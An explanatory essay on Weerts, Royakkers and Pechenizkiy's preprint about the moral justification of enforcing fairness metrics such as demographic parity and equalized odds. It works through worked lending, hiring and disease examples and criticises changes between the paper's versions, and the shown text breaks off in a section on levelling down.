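# Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy on the Moral Justification of Fairness-Aware Machine Learning

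## The paper, its authors and the question it asks

Banks, employers, hospitals and government agencies use machine learning models to predict whether a person will, for example, repay a loan, do a job well or fall ill. The model learns statistical patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Its prediction helps determine what happens to the *decision subject*, the person it is about. If the past cases reflect discrimination, the model is likely to reproduce it. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists have developed two kinds of tool to counter this. A *fairness metric* is a statistic that compares a model's predictions or errors across groups, such as women and men. A *fairness-aware algorithm* is a procedure that trains or adjusts a model to satisfy a chosen metric while predicting as well as possible.

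In *Does the End Justify the Means?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) ask whether enforcing a metric in this way is morally justified, including whether it makes the result better and for whom. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of the men who apply for a loan and 40% of the women, and the bank adjusts it to approve half of each group. Whether the women are better off depends on facts that the approval rates don't show, above all whether the women who received the extra loans can repay them. Weerts and colleagues therefore separate the question of when a metric corresponds to a fair distribution of benefits and burdens from the question of whether an algorithm that enforces the metric brings about that distribution. Other scholars had already written a good deal about the justification of metrics, but as far as Weerts and colleagues know, nobody before them had explicitly extended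 the moral reasoning to the algorithms.

Simply deleting the sensitive feature (sex, say, or ethnicity) from the data rarely solves the problem, as Weerts (2021) explains in her lecture notes, *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness*. Amazon once tried to train a model to screen résumés. The model did not explicitly use the applicant's gender, but it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Other features act as proxies for the deleted one, and several that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal it quite accurately. Deleting all of them would remove much of the information that makes the model useful.

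Developers of fairness-aware algorithms have instead intervened at three points. They can change the training data before the model learns from them (pre-processing). They can build the fairness requirement into training, for instance by adding it to the quantity that training minimises (constrained learning). Or they can correct a finished model by altering its parameters or predictions (post-processing). Weerts and colleagues use a post-processing method by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro (2016) as their test case. It takes the scores of a finished model and chooses a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes with an element of chance.

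### The authors

Mykola Pechenizkiy, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, helped to invent the kind of method that he and his coauthors question in the 2022 paper. With Toon Calders and Faisal Kamiran he wrote *Building Classifiers with Independency Constraints* (2009) and *Discrimination Aware Decision Tree Learning* (2010). Weerts and colleagues place the first among the constrained learning methods and the second among the methods that adjust a finished model.

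He had also examined the philosophy behind the metrics before. In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) paired each definition of fairness then in use with a theory from philosophy or the social sciences. They matched equal shares of positive predictions across groups to a collectivist egalitarianism, the rule that similar individuals should receive similar predictions to an individualist one, and equal true positive rates to John Rawls's equality of opportunity. They then used the known objections to each theory to criticize its metric. Against the Rawlsian metric, for example, they cited Richard Arneson's objection that equality of opportunity cannot deal with stunted ambition or with selection by bigotry, and they doubted that the metric suits domains where race or sex demonstrably affects people's prospects. They closed by recommending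 two theories that machine learning researchers had not yet taken up. Under Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, unequal shares are fair only when they result from people's own decisions. Under Amartya Sen's capability approach, society should compensate people for their unequal powers to turn opportunities into things they can do or be.

The pairing with Rawls is loose because Rawls cared about how people come to be qualified, whereas a true positive rate covers only people who already are. Any fixed pairing of a metric with a theory also leaves out the setting. Weerts and colleagues depart from the earlier paper by holding that the same metric can be defensible in some settings but not others, depending on what caused the difference between the groups and how a prediction affects the person who receives it.

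Lambèr Royakkers, the ethicist of the three, is professor of Ethics of the Digital Society at Eindhoven University of Technology, where he works on the border of ethics, law and technology. He studied mathematics, philosophy and law, and wrote his doctoral thesis at Tilburg on using deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to formalise normative rules.

Hilde Weerts, the lead author, is a computer scientist who took her doctorate with honours at Eindhoven in May 2025. In *The fairness of algorithms*, an interview with the university's news outlet, Cursor, she said she turned to philosophy because she wanted to know what arguments there are for counting something as fair. She also recalled an algorithm that produced equal outcomes mainly because it worked equally poorly for every group, in effect flipping a coin for certain decisions. She and her co-authors make a similar criticism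 of the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. Weerts is now an assistant professor at Eindhoven, and has since raised her doubts about purely technical remedies in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026).

### Three versions of one text

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 17 February 2022. In the abstract, they announced three propositions that can justify fairness metrics and said they would draw on "empirical ethics", the study of moral questions using evidence about what people judge acceptable. They added that the justification of an algorithm can change with one's assumptions about the social context, even when the metric stays the same.

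The abstract of the second version of *Does the End Justify the Means?*, posted on 8 February 2023, emphasizes decision subjects' moral claims to receive a benefit or avoid a burden, and no longer mentions the propositions or the empirical ethics. The authors retitled the third version, of 2 July 2024, *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

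When Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy changed the frame, they also made a stronger claim. In the 2023 abstract, they wrote that enforcing a metric "may not" lead to a fair distribution of outcomes and can have undesirable side effects. In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that enforcement "often" fails to do so and can even harm the people it was meant to protect. In the conclusion of the 2024 text, they returned to "may not", which is the wording their argument supports. They reason from constructed cases, which can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it happens.

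The paper appears to have remained a preprint. Its arXiv record lists no journal reference, the 2023 version has only a placeholder for a publisher's identifier, and Baumann's thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) still cites it as a preprint. Cursor's article on Weerts's doctorate describes criticism like the paper's but does not name the paper.

### Two metrics that cannot both hold

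Weerts and colleagues examine two metrics. Write Y for a person's true class (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ for the model's prediction and A for the person's group. *Demographic parity* requires the share of positive predictions to be the same in any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The true class does not occur in this formula. A lender satisfies it by approving the same proportion of each group, whoever in those groups can repay. *Equalized odds* brings the true class in:

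P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

When y = 1, this is the true positive rate, the share of truly positive people whom the model classifies as positive. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom the model classifies as positive. Both rates must be equal across groups.

The two metrics conflict whenever the groups differ in their *base rate*, the share of a group that truly belongs to the positive class. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are truly positive, and that a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The model then satisfies equalized odds.

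| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 60 | 30 |
| True positives (80% of the truly positive) | 48 | 24 |
| False positives (20% of the truly negative) | 8 | 14 |
| All positive predictions | 56 | 38 |

Demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points. Raising group B to 56 positive predictions would fix that, but only 30 people in group B are truly positive, so at least 26 of the other 70 would be false positives. The false positive rate in group B would then be at least 37%, compared with 20% in group A, and equalized odds would fail.

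No choice of numbers avoids this. A group's share of positive predictions equals TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and π is the base rate. If the two rates are the same in both groups, the gap between the groups' shares is

(TPR − FPR) × (π_A − π_B)

which in the example is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case a truly positive person is no likelier to get a positive prediction than anyone else, and the predictions carry no information. Even a model that never errs violates demographic parity when base rates differ. (In the 2023 version Weerts and colleagues refer for the conflict to Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), whose theorem is really about a third property, calibration, meaning that a given score stands for the same probability in every group. The short calculation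 above is enough.)

Anyone who wants to enforce a metric must therefore choose one, and Weerts and colleagues see this as a moral choice. Someone who enforces demographic parity treats the groups as equally deserving of a positive prediction on average, whatever their members' true class. Someone who enforces equalized odds does so only among people of the same true class.

### Three running examples

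Weerts and colleagues test their claims on three stylised cases, which differ in who gains from a positive prediction.

In *résumé selection* an employer interviews the applicants whom a model ranks highest. The model has learned from the résumés and appraisal scores of current employees. Someone belongs to the positive class if they have the qualities of a high-performing employee. The authors stipulate that all applicants are qualified enough to benefit from an interview, so everyone gains from a positive prediction, including those who would not be high performers. But the number of interviews is limited, so inviting one applicant means not inviting another.

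In *lending*, a model predicts whether an applicant will default within the first year, and a positive prediction means that the applicant gets the loan. The loan benefits people who can repay on time and harms people who will default, since they end up with a debt they cannot afford. The lender has no fixed number of loans and only has to manage its overall risk, so giving one applicant a loan does not prevent another from getting one.

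In *Disease detection*, patients predicted to have a deadly disease receive preventive treatment with severe side effects. The treatment helps those who have the disease and only harms everyone else.

In résumé selection, an equal share of positive predictions is an equal share of something good, at least by stipulation. In the other two cases, an equal share may bring both help and harm, in proportions that can differ between groups.

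### The egalitarian background

Group fairness metrics all require some kind of equality, so Weerts and colleagues look for a justification for them in *egalitarianism*, the family of theories on which people's shares of some good should be equal in some respect. They start from equality of opportunity, the principle that positions should be open to everyone with the relevant attributes and that selectors should judge applicants on those attributes alone.

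On the *formal* reading, justice requires nothing more. An airline that hires pilots strictly by flying hours complies, provided the hours are relevant to the job, even if only wealthy families can pay for them. Formal equality of opportunity forbids selection by race or sex but allows criteria that correlate strongly with either, as long as they measure merit. It does not even require that every group have some chance of success.

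On the *substantive* reading, people must also have a real chance to become qualified. Weerts and colleagues use two versions of it. Rawls holds that people with similar innate talent and ambition should have the same prospects whatever their social background, and that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the most disadvantaged. On this view, the airline's policy is unjust as long as a gifted child from a poor family cannot get the hours. *Luck egalitarians* hold that inequalities are just only if they result from informed, free choice, so someone born into a poor household has a complaint that someone who knowingly gambled and lost does not. This can require more than Rawls's principle does, because innate talent is also a matter of luck. Dworkin's theory, as Gajane and Pechenizkiy describe it, requires society to offset differences in natural endowment,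 which equality of opportunity treats as facts of nature and does not correct.

Luck egalitarians disagree about how to distinguish choice from luck. If a patient's risk of disease comes partly from smoking, and the patient grew up among smokers, it is hard to say how much of the risk is due to choice. A developer who wants to correct a model on luck egalitarian grounds has to answer that question, and cannot do so from the data.

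Egalitarians must also say what people should have equal amounts of. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2018), an overview of the philosophical debate for computer scientists, discusses this as the "currency" of egalitarianism. Philosophers have proposed welfare, resources and capabilities. People who use demographic parity in effect treat the predictions themselves as the currency. Weerts and colleagues propose instead to count the net benefit or harm that a prediction brings to the decision subject. To represent this, they add a "utility space" to an earlier framework by Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi (2021).

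## When a fairness metric matches a fair distribution

Demographic parity looks most plausible when one group does worse than another for an unfair reason. If women have lower appraisal scores because their managers were prejudiced, a model that invites fewer women to interview passes the prejudice on, and equal selection rates seem the obvious remedy. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (another name for demographic parity), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) stated this intuition as a general rule, defended it as well as they could, and then found cases in which it fails, which Weerts and colleagues take as their starting point.

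### The case from causes

Hertweck and colleagues follow a person from birth to the model's decision through four "spaces", each a set of facts about that person. At every step, a bias can make groups more unequal.

| Space | What it contains | Example in hiring | Bias on the way to the next space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Innate potential | A talent for selling | *Life's bias*: circumstances affect whether people realise their potential |
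| Construct | Realised characteristics | How well the applicant sells now | *Measurement bias*: the data systematically misstate these characteristics |
| Observed | The recorded data | Résumé, test scores | *Technical bias*: the model adds inequality of its own |
| Decision | The model's predictions | Interview or rejection | |

The last three spaces come from Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian (2016), who did not separate innate potential from realised ability. Hertweck and colleagues separate them because the difference matters morally, and illustrate it with Reuben Binns's lending example. Suppose the records show that women repay late more often than men. This could be measurement bias, if clerks gave men more leeway with deadlines and women who repay just as well therefore have worse records. It could also be life's bias, if women really do repay late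 more often because they are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that measurement bias and life's bias both call for correction because the people affected are not responsible for either. An applicant has no control over the errors in her record, so it is unfair to make her bear the consequences. She also has no control over the circumstances in which she grew up, so anyone who wants to keep measurement bias out of the decision has the same reason to keep out life's bias.

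As it stands, this argument proves too much, since people's abilities also reflect their own choices. Hertweck and colleagues therefore restrict it to *unjust* life's bias, and what counts as unjust depends on one's theory of justice. A critic might say that if two groups start with the same potential and one ends up behind, something other than free choice must have held it back. Hertweck and colleagues answer with two examples. On some views, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in one culture and gives its children an advantage. And a health service that spends more on screening a population prone to a genetic disease creates unequal circumstances, but does so justly. However, luck egalitarians would reject the claim about bedtime stories, and the screening example drops the assumption that the groups have equal potential.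 For a luck egalitarian who assumes equal potential, the critic seems to be right, and nearly every gap between groups will count as unjust.

Under the final rule, a developer should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. This explains why the same gap in selection rates can be acceptable in one setting and not in another, and why a developer cannot tell from the data whether it is acceptable. In Binns's case, two quite different histories leave the same repayment records.

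### Where the rule fails

Hertweck and colleagues offer a counterexample to the "if" half of their rule. They imagine a severe congenital disorder for which all children have the same innate risk. Pollution raises that risk, and discrimination has pushed mothers from one group into poor neighbourhoods near chemical factories. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes recurrent migraine, and a perfectly accurate test shows who needs it. The rule's two conditions, equal potential and unjust life's bias, both hold. Yet parity would mean withholding the therapy from some children who need it or giving it to some who don't. Under the accurate test everyone gets what is best for them, so nobody has even a provisional complaint, and any step towards parity harms someone and helps no one. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this is not the usual utilitarian objection that parity lowers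 total welfare. That objection would allow some people to lose so that others gain more, whereas nobody has to lose in this case.

Hertweck and colleagues' case against the "only if" half concerns rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mostly in a dense city and the other mostly in the suburbs, but not because of any injustice. A system that maximises lives saved sends its drones to the city, so city dwellers are, say, ten times more likely to survive. Hertweck and colleagues hold that fairness calls for parity here, weighed against lives saved, even if neither condition of the rule holds. They concede that this case is weaker. It also supports something slightly different from parity. They think everyone deserves the same chance of rescue, and equal selection rates would not provide that because a drone succeeds less often in the suburbs.

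Hertweck and colleagues conclude that one cannot decide whether parity is right from the causes of an inequality, and suggest looking at how predictions distribute utility. They therefore disagree with Weerts and colleagues less than the 2023 version of *Does the End Justify the Means?* suggests. That version presents the rule as Hertweck and colleagues' main proposition and criticises it, mentioning only in passing that they had seen the problem. The 2024 version credits them with the counterexamples.

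### The utility space

Weerts and colleagues add a fifth space, the *utility space*, which represents the value of a prediction to the decision subject. In résumé selection this value depends only on the prediction, but in lending and disease detection it also depends on the person's realised characteristics in the construct space. Groups may therefore be equal in the utility space despite different selection rates, or unequal despite the same rate.

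A further distortion, *unequal utility*, arises when the same prediction benefits or harms one group more than another. An interview is worth more to someone without a job, and needless treatment does more damage to someone in poor health. As with life's bias, Weerts and colleagues distinguish just from unjust cases. A wrongful refusal does more harm to a borrower whom other lenders turn away out of unconscious bias, and this is unjust because it is a matter of bad luck. The greater harm is not unjust if the borrower deliberately withholds payment.

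Weerts and colleagues use "utility" to specify what should be equal between groups. They count only the effect on the decision subject, leaving out the lender's profit and the wider benefit to society. In a footnote, they distance their use of the term from utilitarianism, which seeks the largest total utility, whoever receives it.

They also changed the new space's role between versions. In 2023 they wrote that utility *ought* to depend on either potential or realised characteristics, and in 2024 that it *may* depend on realised characteristics. The later wording is clearer because it separates the factual question of what a loan does for someone from the moral question of what that person's share should depend on.

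### The disease example in numbers

Weerts and colleagues adapt the congenital disorder case to show that unjust life's bias does not always justify parity. In their version, everyone has the same innate risk of a deadly disease, but members of group A more often live where affordable, nutritious food is scarce, and historical injustice has left them without the means to move. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and 200 in A and 100 in B will fall ill without preventive treatment. The table compares perfect prediction with three ways of reaching parity, assuming doctors always start with the people who need treatment.

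| Policy | Treated in A | Treated in B | Ill people in A left untreated | Healthy people in B treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Parity at 150 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Parity at 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Weerts and colleagues write that parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer people in group A. This is true only if doctors diagnose 100 or 150 people in each group, in which case some members of group A, which suffered the injustice, go without treatment they need. If doctors diagnose 200 in each group, 100 healthy people in group B suffer severe side effects instead. None of the three policies makes anyone in group A better off than perfect prediction would. All three make 100 mistakes, so they are equally accurate overall, and the choice between them depends on how much worse it is to miss a deadly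 disease than to treat someone needlessly.

The problem also arises when prediction is imperfect. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) describes a cancer drug that cures everyone but gives some patients serious side effects. It measures loss in years of healthy life, with 0 for a cured patient without side effects, 0.4 for an untreated patient and 0.8 for a patient with side effects. A treated patient whose chance of avoiding side effects is p has an expected loss of 0.8 × (1 − p), so treatment is worthwhile only when p is at least 0.5. The hospital already treats everyone above that level. If patients in a minority tend to have a lower p, treating more of them to reach parity means treating people who can expect to be worse off with the drug than without it. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 0.48 with the drug and 0.4 without.

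### What each metric equalises

A derivation shows when each metric amounts to an equal distribution of utility. Let u_TP, u_FP, u_FN and u_TN be the values to the decision subject of a true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative, and assume for now that they are the same in both groups.

If only the prediction matters, as in résumé selection, everyone selected receives some value g and everyone rejected some value r. A group's average utility is then

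r + (g − r) × P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

As long as g and r differ, the groups' average benefits are equal exactly when their selection rates are equal, so demographic parity is the right measure of equal average benefit. This no longer holds once the benefit also depends on the true class. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, give an example from college admissions, valuing a completed degree at 170,000 and, in the simplest case, every other outcome at zero. If a college admits 80% of both groups, but the completion rate among those admitted is 20 percentage points lower in one group, demographic parity holds, but the group with the lower completion rate gains 27,200 less per applicant (0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000).

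Where the true class does matter, the expected utility of a truly positive person and of a truly negative person are

V₁ = u_FN + TPR × (u_TP − u_FN)

V₀ = u_TN + FPR × (u_FP − u_TN)

Equalized odds makes TPR and FPR the same in both groups, which makes V₁ and V₀ the same too. People of the same true class therefore get the same expected benefit, whichever group they belong to. Baumann and colleagues state the exact conditions, which the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* repeats: each outcome must be worth the same in both groups, and the prediction must make some difference to people of either class.

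Group averages are another matter. Under equalized odds they differ by

(π_A − π_B) × (V₁ − V₀)

which is zero only if the base rates are equal or if truly positive and truly negative people fare equally well. Perfect prediction in the disease example satisfies equalized odds. Suppose a healthy untreated person has a well-being of 10, a treated person 6 because of the side effects, and an untreated ill person 0. Group A then averages 9.2 and group B 9.6. Parity at 200 brings group B down to 9.2 as well, so it does equalise the averages, but only by harming 100 people in B without helping anyone in A.

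The comparison of group averages reverses if we count only the benefit that treatment adds. Each ill person gains 6, so the average gain is 1.2 per person in group A and 0.6 in group B, which puts B behind instead of A. Within each true class, the groups come out equal whichever way we count. This is a good reason to compare people within a true class when their benefit depends on that class, provided that people in the same class have equal moral claims. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) state a similar assumption in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, where equalized odds matches Rawlsian equality of opportunity only if everyone with the same true label is equally accountable for it.

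In the 2023 version, Weerts and colleagues held that equalized odds presupposes a utility function in which false positives and false negatives have the same value, and in which errors are worth the same in every group. The derivation shows that they were right to require equal values across groups, but that the two kinds of error need not be equally bad, because u_FP occurs only in V₀ and u_FN only in V₁. Even if a missed disease is a hundred times worse than a needless treatment, equalized odds still gives ill people in both groups the same prospects. Fadina and Schmidt also assume, unnecessarily, that the two kinds of error are equally bad when they prove that equalized odds and equal base rates together leave neither group at a disadvantage.

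In the 2024 version, Weerts and colleagues dropped the claim and used the same utility function against equalized odds. Their counterexample is a model that is equally accurate for both groups but makes only false positives in group A and only false negatives in group B. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of them truly positive, and the model makes 10 mistakes in each. If every correct prediction is worth 1 and every mistake 0, both groups average 0.9, although equalized odds fails. The averages match here only if correct positive and negative predictions are worth the same, which Weerts and colleagues do not mention. The example shows that averages can be equal without equalized odds, but not that the result is fair, since a truly positive person can expect 1 in group A and only 0.8 in group B. If the predictions decide who is treated for an illness, an ill person in group B does not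 benefit when healthy members of the group are spared needless treatment.

### Which bias supports which metric

The 2024 version gives the following conditions for when a metric measures fairness. They leave open whether anyone should enforce the metric.

| Source of the inequality | Metric it can support | Moral assumption | Empirical assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust life's bias, where the prediction affects everyone alike | Demographic parity | Substantive equality: unjust circumstances should not determine people's prospects | Equal base rates in the potential space |
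| Unjust life's bias, where benefit depends on the true class | Equalized odds, in some cases | Substantive equality: a wronged group can object to errors that reproduce the injustice | Reliable data on the true class |
| Measurement bias | Demographic parity | Formal equality: equally qualified people deserve equal treatment | Equal base rates in the construct space |
| Technical bias | Equalized odds | Formal equality, as above | Reliable data; equal base rates |
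| Unequal utility | Neither in general | Substantive equality: people should not lose out through bad luck | Depends on what each outcome is worth to each group |

Résumé selection fits the first row. Even there, Weerts and colleagues expect parity to help little, because a correction made when people apply comes long after the bad schooling, and getting an interview does not guarantee fair treatment in the rest of the procedure. For technical bias, they imagine health indicators that reveal a disease well in women but poorly in men. Men then face more errors for a reason unrelated to their health.

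The argument for equalized odds under unjust life's bias is less secure. In the 2023 version Weerts and colleagues had reserved equalized odds for cases without measurement bias or unjust life's bias. In 2024 they extended it with a lending example. If injustice has raised women's default rate, a model will tend to refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, and a lender can correct this by being more lenient towards women. They interpret such a policy as putting a higher cost on mistakes against women, which historical injustice could justify. (They call these mistakes false positives, but where a positive prediction means a loan, a wrongful refusal is a false negative.)

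But if a wrongful refusal harms a woman twice as much as it harms a man, equalized odds does not give them equal prospects. If the harm to a man counts as 1 and the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, a creditworthy woman has an expected loss of 0.4 and a creditworthy man one of 0.2. To equalise the losses, the lender would have to raise the rate for women to 90%. The greater harm to women is therefore a reason to give them a higher true positive rate than men, which equalized odds does not allow.

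### The change of verdict on measurement bias

Weerts and colleagues changed their view most visibly on measurement bias. Hertweck and colleagues' argument implies that if two groups are equally qualified and the data misrepresent this, developers should enforce parity. In 2023 Weerts and colleagues replied, "We believe this to be the wrong conclusion." They gave the example of a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group. Doctors who treat more members of that group cannot tell whom the treatment will help. In 2024 they accepted parity as a measure of fairness under measurement bias, assuming equal true base rates, but used the same example to argue against enforcing it.

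Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy changed their conclusion more than their argument. In 2023 they already accepted that a fair classifier will exhibit parity when true base rates are equal, but they objected to imposing parity on an arbitrary classifier. In both versions they also reject equalized odds in this case, because developers would have to compute the error rates from the incorrect labels.

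Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy's condition improves on Hertweck and colleagues' final rule, which requires only equal *potential*. Under that rule, developers would have to enforce parity even if two groups differ in ability for just reasons and the data merely exaggerate the difference. But the improved condition relies on an assumption that nobody can check against the data, because measurement bias makes the data misstate the true base rates.

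Weerts and colleagues (2024) write that, with equal true base rates, a classifier that distributes utility equally across groups will satisfy parity. As a claim about measurement, this is correct if utility depends only on the prediction. If utility also depends on the true class, their own counterexample to equalized odds is an exception. In it, both groups have 50 truly positive people and the same average utility, but the model selects 60 people from group A and 40 from group B. Requiring equal expected utility within each true class would save the claim, because it makes the true and false positive rates equal and, with equal base rates, the selection rates too. But the counterexample does not distribute utility equally in that sense, so Weerts and colleagues cannot keep both the claim and the counterexample without changing what they mean by an equal distribution.

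### Luck, choice and the value of outcomes

The luck egalitarian arguments depend on separating luck from choice, and Weerts and colleagues concede that this is not always possible. Heidari and colleagues assume that one can separate the features people are accountable for from those they are not, and leave that decision to stakeholders and experts. The economist John Roemer, whom they cite, proposes that societies decide democratically.

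Roemer also proposes comparing effort across groups by ranking people within their own group. In Heidari and colleagues' example, Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. A Rawlsian would give Alice the same job prospects as Bob, who has the same education, while Roemer would give her the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex. This avoids having to work out how much of Alice's education comes from her own effort. But it treats the whole difference between the men's and women's distributions of education as luck, which is the point in dispute.

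Valuing outcomes is no easier. Weerts and colleagues admit that assigning numbers to outcomes is inherently political, and think it helps somewhat that they consider only the decision subject. This spares them from weighing a bank's profit against a borrower's debt, but a hospital would still have to decide how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed disease. In the nutrition example, the choice between parity at 100 and at 200 depends on that judgment. Baumann and colleagues likewise call utility functions difficult to define in practice and offer no general method.

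A developer also cannot avoid the problem by keeping the differences between groups small. Fadina and Schmidt prove that if no relevant probability differs between the groups by more than ε, and no relevant difference in value exceeds K, the disadvantage in average utility is at most 3εK. If ε is one percentage point and K is 100,000, this bound still allows an average disadvantage of up to 3,000 per person. A developer can use equalized odds without deciding which kind of error is worse, but must still assume that each outcome is worth the same in both groups. That assumption is least likely to hold where one group is poorer or in worse health.

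## Whether enforcing the metric makes the outcome fair

A bank or a hospital can know that a fair model would satisfy a metric without having such a model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, still made a good case for enforcing the metric. Their method adjusts any trained model without retraining it, and needs only aggregate figures on how scores, groups and true outcomes are related. If the original scores are close to the best possible, the adjusted model is close to the best that satisfies equalized odds.

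Their other argument is that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor predictions from applicants to the lender. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort, and then turn away people in that group who would have repaid. Equalized odds removes this option, because the lender's predictions for everyone can be no better than those for the group it predicts worst. Unlike the applicants, the lender can respond by collecting better data.

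Hardt and colleagues estimated this cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that makes money on borrowers whose chance of repaying exceeds 82%. The lender kept 99.3% of its maximum profit with one cut-off for everybody, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under demographic parity, which Hardt and colleagues reject as a notion of fairness. It kept 92.8% under a weaker metric they call *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates.

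Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy also advise using the adjustment only when better features and more data are no longer an option. This seems to conflict with the argument from incentives, since a lender that cannot improve its predictions cannot respond to the incentive. The two are consistent if a regulator imposes the metric first, the lender then improves its predictions as far as it can, and the adjustment is used for any disparity that remains.

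### The Goodhart argument

Under the right assumptions, a fair model satisfies the metric, but Weerts and colleagues point out that unfair models can satisfy it too. A lender meets demographic parity if it approves men and women at the same rate, even if it chooses carefully among the men and at random among the women. An algorithm that searches for the most accurate model with equal rates may return an unfair one, because it selects only for accuracy and equal rates. Equal rates are some evidence of fairness when nobody was aiming for them. They are weaker evidence when an algorithm was designed to produce them, because they then mainly show that the algorithm worked.

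Unlike the usual reading of Goodhart's law, this argument doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour to meet a target. It relies only on the fact that a condition can be necessary for fairness without being sufficient. Hardt and colleagues accept this, and warn that satisfying their metric does not prove that a model is fair.

Hardt and colleagues use two imaginary lending scenarios to prove that no metric based only on race, score and repayment can show whether enforcing it makes the outcome fair. In the first, the best predictor of repayment combines a record of financial activity with an adjustment for the applicant's race, or for a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between the races. They choose the numbers so that race, score and repayment are related in the same way in both scenarios. To satisfy equalized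 odds, each lender must subtract the same race-dependent amount from its scores. This stops the first lender from profiling people by race, but makes the second hold equally wealthy people to different standards.

### How the algorithm works

The model first gives each person a score between 0 and 1, and everyone above a threshold gets a positive prediction. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive. A positive prediction then has the lower expected cost whenever the score exceeds

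t* = (c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FP − c_TN + c_FN − c_TP)

where c_FP is the cost of a false positive, and so on. Weerts and colleagues take this formula from Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If correct decisions cost 0, a false positive 4 and a false negative 1, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If the cost of a false negative rises to 2, the threshold drops to 4/6, or about 0.67, and more people get a positive prediction. If the cost of a false positive doubles to 8 instead, the threshold rises to 8/9, or about 0.89.

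Weerts and colleagues mislabel wrongful refusals in the lending example, and the formula also shows why this matters. They link a more lenient policy for women to a higher cost for false positives, which is right only if "positive" means a predicted default. If it means a granted loan, a higher false positive cost raises the threshold and makes it harder for women to borrow.

Lowering a threshold catches more of the people who are truly positive, but also more of those who aren't. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the model's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). Guessing gives the diagonal. Each group has its own curve, and the higher it is, the better the scores separate the two classes within that group.

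To enforce demographic parity, the algorithm only has to set a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds is harder, because both groups must be at the same point in the plot, and their curves may meet only at the corners, where everybody or nobody gets a positive prediction. Hardt and colleagues therefore mix two thresholds within a group. People above the higher one get a positive prediction, people below the lower one get a negative prediction, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between. The group's rates then lie on the straight line between two points of its curve, so the algorithm can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by making predictions for the group worse. It cannot reach a point above the curve, because mixing thresholds does not make the scores more informative.

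### Patients without symptoms

Weerts and colleagues give the example of a disease that often causes no symptoms in one group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in each group need treatment, and the test detects 90 of them in group B but only 50 in group A, with no false alarms.

To treat 90 people in each group, doctors would have to treat 40 more people in group A. The data don't show which of the remaining 950 are ill, so the doctors would in effect pick at random. Since 50 of the 950 are ill, about 2 of the 40 would need the treatment, and the other 38 would suffer severe side effects without benefiting. Treatment rates would be equal, but 90 ill people would be treated in group B and only about 52 in group A.

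An algorithm that maximises accuracy under parity would choose this option. It results in about 96 mistakes, compared with 100 if doctors treat 50 people in each group and 60 without parity. Using the values from the nutrition example (10 for a healthy untreated person, 6 for anyone treated and 0 for an ill untreated person), the extra treatments bring group A about 13 points of benefit and 152 of harm. Parity was supposed to protect group A but leaves it worse off. The group needs a better test, which changing the threshold can't provide.

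### Levelling down

Enforcing equalized odds can fail in a different way, by making predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other. Suppose each group has 100 ill and 900 healthy people, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for group A, but rates of 0.7 and 0.2 for group B. The thresholds for B are already as good as its scores allow, so the algorithm has to worsen A's rates to match B's.

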